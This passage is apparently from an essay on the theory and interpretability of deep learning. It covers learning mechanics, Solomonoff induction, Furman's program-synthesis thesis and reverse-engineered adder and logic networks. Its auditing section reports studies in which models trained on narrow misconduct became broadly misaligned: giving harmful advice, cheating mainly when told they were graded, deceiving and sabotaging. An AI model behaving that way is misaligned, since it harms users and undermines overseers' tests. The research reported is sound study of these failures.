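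In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue from five lines of evidence that a mathematical theory of training is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, because it describes how weights move under gradients much as physical mechanics describes how objects move under forces. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access, since researchers can inspect the architecture, data, objective and learning rule.

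One is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. The simplest interesting case has two weights in a row, a and b, and no activation function, so its output is abx. Suppose the right answer is sx, for some positive number s, and the inputs have an average square of 1. Let the loss be half the mean squared error. If a and b start equal and the learning rate is very small, their product p = ab follows the equation

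dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway to s at time 1.9 when s is 2, and at time 3.5 when s is 1. Larger networks of this kind, called deep linear networks, can contain many such components, and under suitable conditions they learn the strongest first. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

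Their next line of evidence comes from letting a network's size go to infinity, as physicists do when they derive the ideal gas law. Very wide networks have two modes of learning. In the "lazy" mode, the weights and hidden features barely change, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In the "rich" mode, the hidden features adapt to the data. The same distinction appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units and found that multiplying its output by 30 made the learning lazy, while multiplying by 0.1 made it rich.

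They also point to simple regularities in experiments. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law when engineers increase the model's size, the data or the amount of computation. When a network is trained on all its data at once with learning rate η, the sharpest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. If the loss were a simple parabola with curvature λ, each update would multiply the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so updates would overshoot by more and more once λ exceeded 2/η.

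The remaining evidence suggests that some details of a training setup matter little. Engineers can often double both the learning rate and the number of examples in each update, halve the number of updates, and have the weights follow nearly the same path. Networks with different architectures can also behave very similarly. For instance, two kinds of image generator produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues think these similarities suggest that a simple explanation may exist, though they warn that how similar two networks' internal representations appear depends on how researchers compare them.

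Most of these results concern totals and averages by design. Simon and colleagues think following individual weights in a large network is almost hopeless, and they say the theory should not aim to describe everything. The theory on its own won't reveal what a network's features mean, and they expect it to fail for many small or handmade networks. The XOR network, with its nine weights and biases, is probably one of these.

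Lillicrap and Kording had warned against this sort of analogy with physics. A few quantities such as temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each cell in a brain may be unique and have a memory going back to birth. This is a good reason to doubt that a few averages could capture what a network has learned about balloons. It is a weaker objection to learning mechanics, which uses averages mainly to predict things like the loss, which hardly depend on such details.

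Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They say that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms networks contain, and that much work remains to explain how and why these form. They hope that learning mechanics will show when common assumptions of interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in a network's activations. But researchers have not yet agreed on a mathematical definition of a feature, and no theory can reliably predict how steep the power laws will be in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues expect progress on both within the next decade.

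### Opacity of the trained model and opacity of learning

Lillicrap and Kording said that we undeniably understand the code that trains a network. Stein and Raidl dispute that this means we understand how the network learns. They distinguish prediction opacity, our ignorance of what real-world patterns a trained network has encoded, from learning opacity, our ignorance of how its weights develop during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. Researchers who have the code, the data and every setting can describe the learning process with perfect accuracy, yet many of its phenomena still surprise them.

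Stein and Raidl attribute this to features that training shares with complex natural systems, such as feedback. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the current weights, and the updates then change those weights. A large network has so many of these dependencies that researchers can rarely find a useful formula for how its weights change during training, and have to learn from experiments instead.

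Training can also be sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one experiment Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned successfully when its random starting weights were drawn from one distribution but failed to learn when they were drawn from another that differed in a single parameter. In another, an imperceptible change to one training image altered the trained network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that researchers often lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to predict the general character of a result without calculating it and to control the result.

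Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity cannot be removed, because removing the sensitivity and feedback would fundamentally change how networks learn. Their evidence supports this better for individual predictions than for training as a whole. For instance, they say that choosing the starting weights is often guesswork, but Simon and colleagues describe a standard rule for how large those weights should be and derive it from elementary probability. Average accuracy can also stay almost the same when sixteen predictions change. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right level of coarse detail, which is close to the strategy of learning mechanics.

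### What an auditor can learn from the recipe

Coarse predictions are of limited use to an auditor who has to decide whether a particular network is safe to use. In principle, the auditor could use the code, the data in the right order and the random starting weights to repeat the training and get the same network, apart from small rounding differences between machines. But the auditor would then have a second copy, and would still have to test it or examine its internal workings.

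People who choose a model's training data can still be badly wrong about the result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved language model to write insecure code. To their surprise, it became immoral in general, and advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues reported on a version of Anthropic's Claude that they had trained on the worst tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model unless told it was being graded. The two experiments used different models and training methods, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, an auditor who knew only that a model had learned a narrow kind of misconduct could not have predicted how far the misconduct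 would spread.

Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining a finished model's outputs is useful for product assurance and compliance, but they consider it scientifically limited. They also note that when researchers ask which training examples are responsible for a behaviour, they may mean what would usually happen if they changed the examples and trained again, or how each example affected this model in its actual training run. A theory of typical training runs helps mainly with the question about retraining, but an auditor needs to know about the actual run.

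The training recipe is more useful for deciding what to change. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025) reports on an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and also began to deceive and sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. Further training made it behave well in conversation but not in programming, so an auditor who tested only conversations would have missed the problem. When the researchers changed the instructions the model received during training to allow cheating explicitly, the wider misconduct fell sharply. Strict warnings against cheating increased the misconduct. The researchers learned whether changing the recipe had worked by testing the finished models.

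## The view that training is a search for small programs

Wyeth wanted to find algorithms in trained networks and expected little help from studying training. The advocates of learning mechanics study training, but their theory seldom identifies a particular algorithm. In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), a forum post, Zach Furman tries to connect training with the algorithms that researchers sometimes find inside networks. He argues that gradient descent succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. If he is right, these algorithms are the results of that search.

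Furman says the idea is common among interpretability researchers and at the leading AI companies, though few people defend it in public, and he doesn't claim it as his own. He describes the post as a snapshot of a hypothesis rather than finished research.

### Solomonoff induction

Training examples alone never determine what a learner should predict next. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. We see that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and have to guess its value at 0. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct for exactly one nineteenth of them. Most people would guess the rule f(x) = x, which gives 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits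 the observations just as well, and it gives 9.

The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that a learner that treats all functions alike can do no better than chance. To do better, it needs an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Past experience doesn't remove this need, because guessing which kind of function will come next is another learning problem.

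In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that favors short programs. Solomonoff induction considers every possible program and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. It discards programs that contradict the data and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. If f(x) = x takes 20 bits to write and the cubic takes 50, the first has 2³⁰ (about a billion) times the weight of the second, so the combined prediction heavily favors 0.

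Programs may also predict probabilities instead of certainties. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that a weighted mixture of predictors does nearly as well as any predictor in it. Let ξ(x) be the probability that the mixture assigns to a whole sequence of observations x, and μ(x) the probability that one program of L bits assigns to it. Since the mixture includes this program with weight 2⁻ᴸ,

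ξ(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴸ μ(x)

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + L

The negative logarithm is a standard measure of total prediction error, so the mixture's error exceeds the program's by at most L bits, however long the sequence is. The proof does not assume that the world is simple. Furman warns that some other arguments for Solomonoff induction are circular because they assume that a short program produced the data.

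No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence of bits by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Every neural network therefore fails on some sequence that another program would predict perfectly, so deep learning can at best approximate Solomonoff induction.

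The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the cubic is a single symbol and f(x) = x takes a page. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any preference is a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose measuring length relative to the information a learner already has. The words "Text of Hamlet" specify the play for a reader who has memorised it, but other readers need the full text or directions to a copy. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival can outpredict this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This is a reasonable way to choose a language for an ideal learner, but it does not tell us in which language, if any, gradient descent prefers short programs.

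### What counts as a program

Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. This is narrower than the trivial sense in which every neural network is a program because a computer can run it. Circuits of logic gates fit Furman's definition, and so does a Turing machine, a theoretical model of a computer that reads one cell of its tape at a time. Without the limit on inputs, a single piece could take all the inputs and look up the answer in a table. For the parity of 20 bits, the table would have about a million rows, while a chain of XORs needs only 76 gates.

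Furman argues that training finds an "effective program", which may be much simpler than the network that runs it. He compares the network's architecture to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a generic grid of logic blocks that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The grid is the same whatever the chip does, and the program found by training corresponds to the configuration. The values that pass between the program's parts can be continuous, so this claim is weaker than Wyeth's claim that trained networks are digital.

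For direct evidence, he relies on the vision circuits described by Olah and colleagues and on a small network that learned a trigonometric method for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. He admits that such clean and complete results are very rare.

### Why most networks look messy

If networks generally learn programs, one would expect researchers to find them more often. Furman replies that researchers may be looking at the wrong level, and cites an experiment on a computer chip as support. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Their simulation tracked 3,510 transistors while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

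In one test, researchers forced the transistors on one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, and for 1,560 none of the games started. Another 186 transistors stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors also switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. The analysis detected some real signals, including the chip's clock, but fell far short of explaining the chip in terms of registers and adders, as electrical engineering students learn to do.

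The chip runs programs, so the failure of these methods does not show that a system has none. Furman points out that a single transistor can help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. He would expect a single neuron to have several uses too if a network's program had parts that did not line up with individual neurons. So the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and cars is not evidence against his view.

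It is not evidence for his view either, because a network without such a program could look just as messy. Jonas and Kording knew that the chip had a hierarchy of parts because engineers had designed it with one. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* describes this prior knowledge as crucial to the experiment. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that we do not know whether the brain can be described by such a hierarchy. We do not know this for most neural networks either. Jonas and Kording themselves advised scepticism about generalising from processors to brains.

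The comparison also fails because the processor reads a game's code from memory outside the chip. Even a perfect understanding of its transistors would therefore not reveal the rules of Donkey Kong. A trained network has no separate store of code, so any program it has learned must be in its weights, which researchers can already inspect.

Inspection may not help researchers much if they don't know what to look for. Jonas and Kording thought they would have done better with a theory that told them to search for adders. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies the lesson of the chip to AI models, agrees that the study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do what. The language model GPT-3 has about 50 million times as many weights as the chip has transistors. Barez and colleagues also mention recent work suggesting that some of a network's meaningful computations can't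 be described faithfully in natural language.

Furman's answer makes his thesis harder to test. If clean circuits count in its favour and messy networks never count against it, interpretability research can support the thesis but never weaken it. He suggests that the clean circuits come from networks with strong constraints, such as sparse connections, which forced the program into a readable form. Some researchers have trained networks with an extra penalty that encourages separate modules. They thought the penalty created the modules, whereas Furman thinks it reveals modules that already exist. The experiments do not settle this, because the penalty may also change what the network learns.

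### Indirect evidence

Furman therefore looks for signs of program search that do not require anyone to decipher a network. He starts with the number of inputs. A one-megapixel photograph gives a network about a million numbers to work with. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but for an arbitrary function the number required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality. One classic result says that to approximate all functions of d inputs to within an error ε, a continuous method of approximation needs at least on the order of

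ε^(−d/r)

adjustable numbers, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With r = 2 and an error of 0.1, this is about 10⁵ for 10 inputs and 10⁵⁰ for 100.

Practical networks work with far fewer, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman thinks this structure is composition, because a small network can perform a task if a small circuit can. He adds that mathematicians have constructed functions that deep networks can compute with a modest number of weights but shallow ones cannot, and that these functions typically involve many steps in sequence.

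Other kinds of structure would also avoid the curse of dimensionality. If the photographs people take vary in only a few dozen important ways, the effective d is a few dozen rather than a million. If functions of more inputs are also smoother, d/r can stay small. Furman concedes that the bound is not specific to composition and that many of the constructed functions are too artificial for us to learn much from them individually. The argument also does not establish whether gradient descent finds a compositional solution when one exists.

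His next piece of evidence is a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on ordinary labelled pictures, then trained the same classifier with the labels scrambled at random. It fitted both sets of training data almost perfectly, but only the version trained on real labels did well on new pictures. Furman explains that training on real labels finds a short program connecting the pictures to their labels, whereas the network has to memorise random labels because no short program produces them.

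A nearest-neighbour classifier, a much cruder method, would give the same contrast without searching for programs. It stores the training pictures and gives each new picture the label of the most similar stored one. It reproduces random labels perfectly and learns nothing useful from them, but with real labels it can do better than chance on new pictures, because similar pictures often show the same thing. The experiment therefore shows that a network's inductive bias suits real pictures, but not that the bias favours short programs.

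Furman also points out that larger networks often do better on new data, despite having more room to memorise. He suggests that extra size gives the search more programs to choose from, while the preference for simplicity stops it from choosing a bad one. This explanation works only if training does prefer simple programs, which is disputed. One commenter found a universal preference for simplicity hard to reconcile with how much it matters which architecture is used, or whether altered copies of the training examples are added. They suggested that the choice of language matters more when data are scarce. On that account, much of what a network learns from a small dataset depends on the engineers' choices as well as on simplicity.

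The last piece of evidence is that different networks often develop similar internal representations. A simple linear map can often translate the activations of one vision network into those of another with a different architecture. Furman suggests that the networks are converging on a small set of very effective programs. He also cites CLIP, a model that represents a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" in similar ways. But CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, so this example is weak evidence of independent convergence.

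The other cases are more interesting, but networks that share their data and training method could become similar by picking up the same statistical regularities, such as the prevalence of edges in photographs, without learning the same program. Furman is unsure whether networks converge because of the problem or because of the search, since gradient descent may steer them towards particular solutions.

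### Whether this is only function fitting

The rival description of deep learning is that it fits a very flexible curve to data. The programmer Zack M. Davis describes deep neural networks as a curve-fitting technique in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, where the last five words of the title are his name for them. A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory thought Furman's claim was much the same, writing that programs are "fancy curves" and that the rest of Furman's post consisted of digressions.

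Furman replied that the commenter had the claim backwards. He was claiming that deep learning, which looks like generic function fitting, behaves like Solomonoff induction, not that searching for a program is one way of fitting a function, which is trivially true. He would not say this of polynomial regression or decision trees, where the practitioner chooses a narrow class of functions to suit the problem.

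Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function if their degree is allowed to grow, as Furman notes elsewhere in the post, so this ability does not set neural networks apart. To distinguish the two, he must also claim that networks represent and find compositional functions efficiently, while polynomials do not.

Part of the disagreement was about terminology. "Program synthesis" has been the name of a research field for about 60 years, and the commenter read the post as a claim about that field's techniques. "Program induction" is the more usual term for learning programs from data, but Furman avoided it because he thinks gradient descent builds a program incrementally instead of going through a list of candidates.

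After this clarification, the commenter objected that the thesis was obvious rather than trivial, asking what else networks could be doing besides looking for fairly simple solutions made of parts. The commenter expected networks to be about as modular as living things, with plenty of odd connections, and to find a "simple-ish" solution rather than the simplest. Furman answered that many people in machine learning do not share this view. But the commenter had agreed only to a weak version of the thesis, that training prefers fairly simple solutions. A method can do this without coming close to Solomonoff induction, and the evidence so far supports the weak version much better than the claim that training approximates Solomonoff induction.

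### Where one program ends and another begins

The stronger version also lacks a definition of which program a given setting of the weights implements. Weights vary smoothly, but programs are discrete, and replacing one addition with a subtraction makes a different program. Furman calls matching the two the representation problem, and concedes that nobody has a satisfactory way to do it.

The two XOR networks from the beginning, one of which counts the ones while the other compares the inputs, show the difficulty. Suppose we put all four hidden units into one network and blend the outputs:

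y = (1 − t)(h₁ − 2h₂) + t(h₃ + h₄)

Here h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The network computes XOR on bits correctly for every t from 0 to 1, but its method changes from counting to comparing as t increases. On the input (0.5, 0.5), its output falls continuously from 1 to 0. There is no natural value of t at which one program replaces the other.

Furman hopes to find boundaries in degeneracies, which are directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. When t is exactly 0, changing the weights into h₃ and h₄ doesn't affect the output, so the network is effectively a smaller one with two hidden units. The same is true of h₁ and h₂ when t is 1. Degeneracy therefore separates the two pure methods from all the mixtures, including t = 0.001, even though that network is still counting for most purposes. Training may well stop near a degenerate point instead of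 exactly on it. Singular learning theory, which studies how degeneracies affect learning, offers measures that come in degrees.

One commenter suggested avoiding the problem by saying that training finds simple functions. The commenter argued that a network is already a program, that all networks with the same architecture and precision have descriptions of the same length, and that how well a network does on new data depends only on the function it computes. Furman replied that the effective program matters because gradient descent can't compare all possible ways of computing a function. It has access only to the current weights and their immediate surroundings, and two networks that compute the same function can develop differently under further training.

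He is right about this, as rescaling a ReLU unit shows. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged, but it doubles the slope of the loss with respect to the outgoing weight and halves the slopes with respect to the incoming weights and bias. After the next update, the original and rescaled networks will usually compute different functions. Training therefore depends on more than the function the network computes, but this example doesn't show that it also depends on a program.

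### How local search could find short programs

The other difficulty Furman concedes is the search problem. Program length does not appear in the loss, so it is unclear how gradient descent could favor short programs. It is also unclear how it could find them in a reasonable time. A 100-bit program is only about a dozen characters long, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ such programs, or about 10³⁰. Even the practical approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time, whereas gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters.

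Training might favour simple functions by favouring small weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that choosing the network with the smallest norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights, strongly favours functions with short programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Weight decay pushes training towards smaller weights, but the result does not show that gradient descent reaches the smallest possible ones. Furman thinks that weight decay explains why the modular-addition network came to rely on its general method, but is unsure how far that explanation extends.

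His own suggestion separates two steps, from the weights to a function and from that function's outputs to the loss. The second step is usually simple. With squared error, moving the outputs in a straight line towards the right answers always reduces the loss. Polynomial regression uses the same loss, so he infers that whatever is special about deep learning lies mostly in the map from weights to functions. Degeneracies in this map could create a preference for simplicity because gradients vanish in degenerate directions, which makes it hard for training to leave degenerate regions, and because more settings of the weights give nearly the same function in those regions.

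To explain why the search is fast, Furman speculates that programs with shared parts are close together in weight space, and that simple programs lie on the way to complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program in stages without trying every alternative. He calls this idea imprecise, and it depends on treating the choice of optimizer, the learning rate and similar details as secondary.

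Even a complete and accurate circuit diagram cannot fill this gap. It shows the program that the search found, but not which other programs the search could have reached or why training did not produce them instead. Even if reverse engineering gave Wyeth everything he wanted, he might still not know why the search succeeded.

A small diagram does not imply that gradient descent could have found the circuit. In the comments, Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but produce outputs that no efficient method can tell from random ones. Gradient descent runs in a feasible amount of time, so if it could learn these functions from examples, it could break modern cryptography. An ideal Bayesian learner does not have this limit because it evaluates every setting of the weights, including those that implement the right program.

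Another commenter had suggested treating deep learning as Solomonoff induction with random weights in place of random programs, so that a function's prior probability is the chance that random weights compute it. Furman thought there was a good chance that this was "like 80% of the story". The rest would have to come from the path that training takes, since what a network learns early can change what it can learn later, which isn't true of a Bayesian learner.

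## Whether trained networks compute digitally

Wyeth expects trained networks to contain digital circuits, while Furman allows the parts of a learned program to exchange continuous values. Researchers can check both views against small networks that they have decoded almost completely. Two of the clearest examples learned to add, a task that engineers solve with a standard circuit of logic gates.

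### A network that adds binary numbers

The textbook circuit adds binary numbers column by column from the right. If a column contains the bits a and b, and c is the carry from the column before, then

sum bit = a XOR b XOR c

carry out = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

Both lines use a XOR b, so each column needs five gates, and adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 40. In the simplest design, the carry moves one column at a time. When the circuit adds 11111111 and 00000001, a carry has to pass through every column.

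The programmer Casey Primozic expected a neural network to add binary numbers like a digital circuit, with neurons as gates and perhaps eight layers to move the carries along. But Primozic reports in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* that a network with three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons, and only 422 weights and biases, learned to add any two 8-bit numbers perfectly, dropping any carry out of the last column.

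The printed weights show how it avoids most of the work. The network receives each 0 as −1 and each 1 as +1. One neuron in the first layer has a bias of −0.25 and these weights:

| Bit | Weight for first number | Weight for second number |
|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4s | 1 | 1 |
| 8s | 1.06 | −1 |
| All higher bits | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the 8s bit is 0 in both numbers, so that its two contributions nearly cancel. If A and B are the numbers formed by the lowest three bits, the neuron's weighted sum works out as

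(A + B)/2 − 3.81

The neuron's weighted sum is −0.31 for 3 + 4 and 0.19 for 3 + 5. It is positive exactly when A + B is at least 8, which is when the textbook circuit would carry a 1 into the 8s column. The neuron does not need the intermediate carries. Its weighted sum is 0.19 for both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, although the textbook circuit carries a 1 out of the 1s column only for 3 + 5.

Primozic compares these doubling weights to a digital-to-analog converter, the component that turns the bits of a sound file into a voltage for a loudspeaker. The neuron applies an activation function shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave, so its output rises and falls as the total grows. This suits binary addition because each binary digit also alternates at a regular interval as one counts up. The later layers combine several of these waves and push the results towards −1 or 1.

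Primozic's design choices limit what the experiment shows about the solutions gradient descent tends to find. He designed the activation function for binary logic, and a single neuron with it can compute any function of two bits, including XOR. Several times during training, he also rounded weights that were close to simple fractions, which probably made the pattern tidier. But an activation function made for gates should have made a gate circuit easier to learn, so it is striking that the network did not use one here. He had seen networks use neurons as gates on other problems. When he replaced the activation function with an ordinary sine, the network added in much the same way.

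### Adding on a circle

The modular-addition network that Furman cites also adds without carries. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in language models. It adds numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It receives each number as one of 113 separate symbols, with no digits, and has to learn from examples how the symbols are related.

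The network represents a number a as an angle of ka/113 turns around a circle, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two angles wraps around after a full turn, just as addition modulo 113 wraps around after 112. The network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and stores each angle as its cosine and sine.

At frequency 14, the number 100 becomes 1400/113 turns, which is 12 whole turns and 140.2°. The number 50 becomes 6 whole turns and 70.1°.

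| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | α = 140.2° | −0.768 | 0.640 |
| 50 | β = 70.1° | 0.341 | 0.940 |

The attention and hidden layers then combine these values, approximately, according to two school identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = −0.262 − 0.602 = −0.864

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = 0.218 − 0.722 = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is also the angle for 37. To read off the answer, the network gives every candidate from 0 to 112 a score. If the candidate's own angle is γ, its score at this frequency is

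cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

Since cos γ and sin γ are fixed for each candidate, the output layer can compute this as a weighted sum. The score is 1 if the angles match and lower otherwise. One frequency alone would be unreliable. The candidate 29 is eight steps from 37, and eight steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn, so 29 gets almost full marks. The other frequencies rule it out. If all five counted equally, the scores would be:

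| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 29 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly increased the loss, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden activations that the output layer uses as cosines and sines, the network did worse than uniform guessing. The account is still approximate, since a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in only 433 of the 512 hidden neurons. Other networks can learn somewhat different methods for the same task.

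Networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 at first appeared to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the wrong choice of coordinates. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network used a few frequencies, much as in addition. A network that looks disordered may therefore have a simple algorithm, though this one again used waves rather than logic gates.

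### Continuous values and digital circuits

A defender of the digital view could point out that both networks use only finitely many values. Each input to the modular-addition network has 113 possible values, so seven bits can label every angle. In the binary adder, A + B takes only 15 values. A circuit could store these labels and look up what to do with each.

A circuit that used seven-bit labels would give the same outputs as the network but would not show why the network produces them. The candidate 29 scores well at frequency 14 because its angle is close to the angle for 37, and the labels do not record which angles are close. The circuit would therefore lack the explanatory faithfulness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for.

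A digital system can also contain more than two physical values. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but engineers call the chip digital because each gate pushes its output back towards one of two levels, so small errors disappear instead of accumulating. A practical test is to change an intermediate value. In a digital circuit, a slight change should have no effect on later values, while a large enough change should flip a bit. In the modular-addition network, slightly changing one cosine slightly changes nearly all 113 scores. The network doesn't restore anything to a fixed level until the end, when it picks the highest score. The binary adder restores its values somewhat earlier, in the layers that flatten the waves.

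By this standard, both networks solve digital tasks by largely analogue methods, even though each has an equivalent Boolean circuit.

### Boolean logic spread over shared neurons

Networks trained on logical formulas are better evidence for the digital view. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) found that these networks compute each AND using a group of neurons, called its code. Different ANDs can share neurons as long as their codes don't overlap too much.

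A small case shows why sharing need not cause mistakes. Suppose a network has to compute (A AND B) OR (C AND D) with three hidden neurons. The code for A AND B is neurons 1 and 2, and the code for C AND D is neurons 2 and 3:

n₁ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

n₂ = ReLU(A + B + C + D − 1)

n₃ = ReLU(C + D − 1)

| Inputs equal to 1 | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
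| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron 2 responds to A and C even though neither AND is true, but no other neuron does. An output neuron that fires only when the layer's total output exceeds 1 therefore gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. Neurons 1 and 3 could compute this formula without neuron 2, but with longer codes a layer can compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

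Adler and colleagues then trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on an OR of eight ANDs. The raw weights looked random. But when they put the two inputs of each AND side by side and kept only the neurons with positive output weights, the two columns of weights in each pair were almost identical. For example, x₃ and x₁₁, which belong to the same AND, had positive weights into the same six neurons, while x₃ and x₄, which belong to different ANDs, shared only two. Neurons with negative output weights lowered the output for false matches such as x₃ and x₄. One of these neurons responded to x₃ and x₄ together, but x₃ and x₁₁ had opposite effects on it that largely cancelled.

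The researchers could recover the formula from the first layer of weights alone. They ignored the signs of the weights and paired each input with the input whose weights were most similar to its own. This procedure almost always recovered the whole formula when the network had seen enough data to learn it well.

Their account also explains a limit on what the networks could learn. In one example, a layer with 32 inputs and 32 neurons has to compute 32 ANDs of four inputs each. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of each neuron's 32 input weights are positive, so the neurons with positive output weights have about 16 × 16 = 256 positive input weights in total. An AND of four inputs uses four of these weights in every neuron of its code. The 256 weights can therefore form 64 groups of four, enough for an average of two neurons per AND. Adler and colleagues observed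 almost exactly this number, and training errors began to appear when the average number of neurons per AND fell below about two.

The researchers fully decoded only two kinds of network, those that learned ORs of ANDs without negated inputs and those that learned a one-dimensional version of a vision task. They found similar codes in networks trained on formulas with negation and on some other logical forms. Nearly all their networks had one hidden layer, and they describe their work on deeper ones as preliminary.

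Even these networks are not strictly digital. Their neurons compute ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), where b can be any suitable number, and the output depends on how strongly each neuron responds. Adler and colleagues call this "soft Boolean logic". They suspect that it is central to many more complex computations in neural networks, but their evidence comes from tasks they built from AND and OR. Binary addition can also be built from AND and OR, but Primozic's network did not learn it that way, probably because neurons are good at adding. A network can easily approximate AND and OR by comparing a sum with a threshold, but for binary addition it can use the sum directly, without the gates.

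### Turning a classifier into AND and OR

A network can have an exact logical description even if it never learned a logical formula. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) starts from the fact that the largest of several numbers is at least zero if any of them is, and the smallest is at least zero only if all of them are. The maximum therefore acts as OR, and the minimum as AND.

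This method works neatly on the ReLU network for XOR of Goodfellow and his co-authors. Let s = x₁ + x₂, and count an output of at least 0.5 as 1. The network then answers 1 when

max(0, s) + min(0, −2(s − 1)) − 0.5 ≥ 0

The maximum gives an OR of two cases. If we choose 0 from it, the left side is at most −0.5, so that case always fails. If we choose s, the condition has to hold for both choices in the minimum:

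(s − 0.5 ≥ 0) AND (s − 2(s − 1) − 0.5 ≥ 0)

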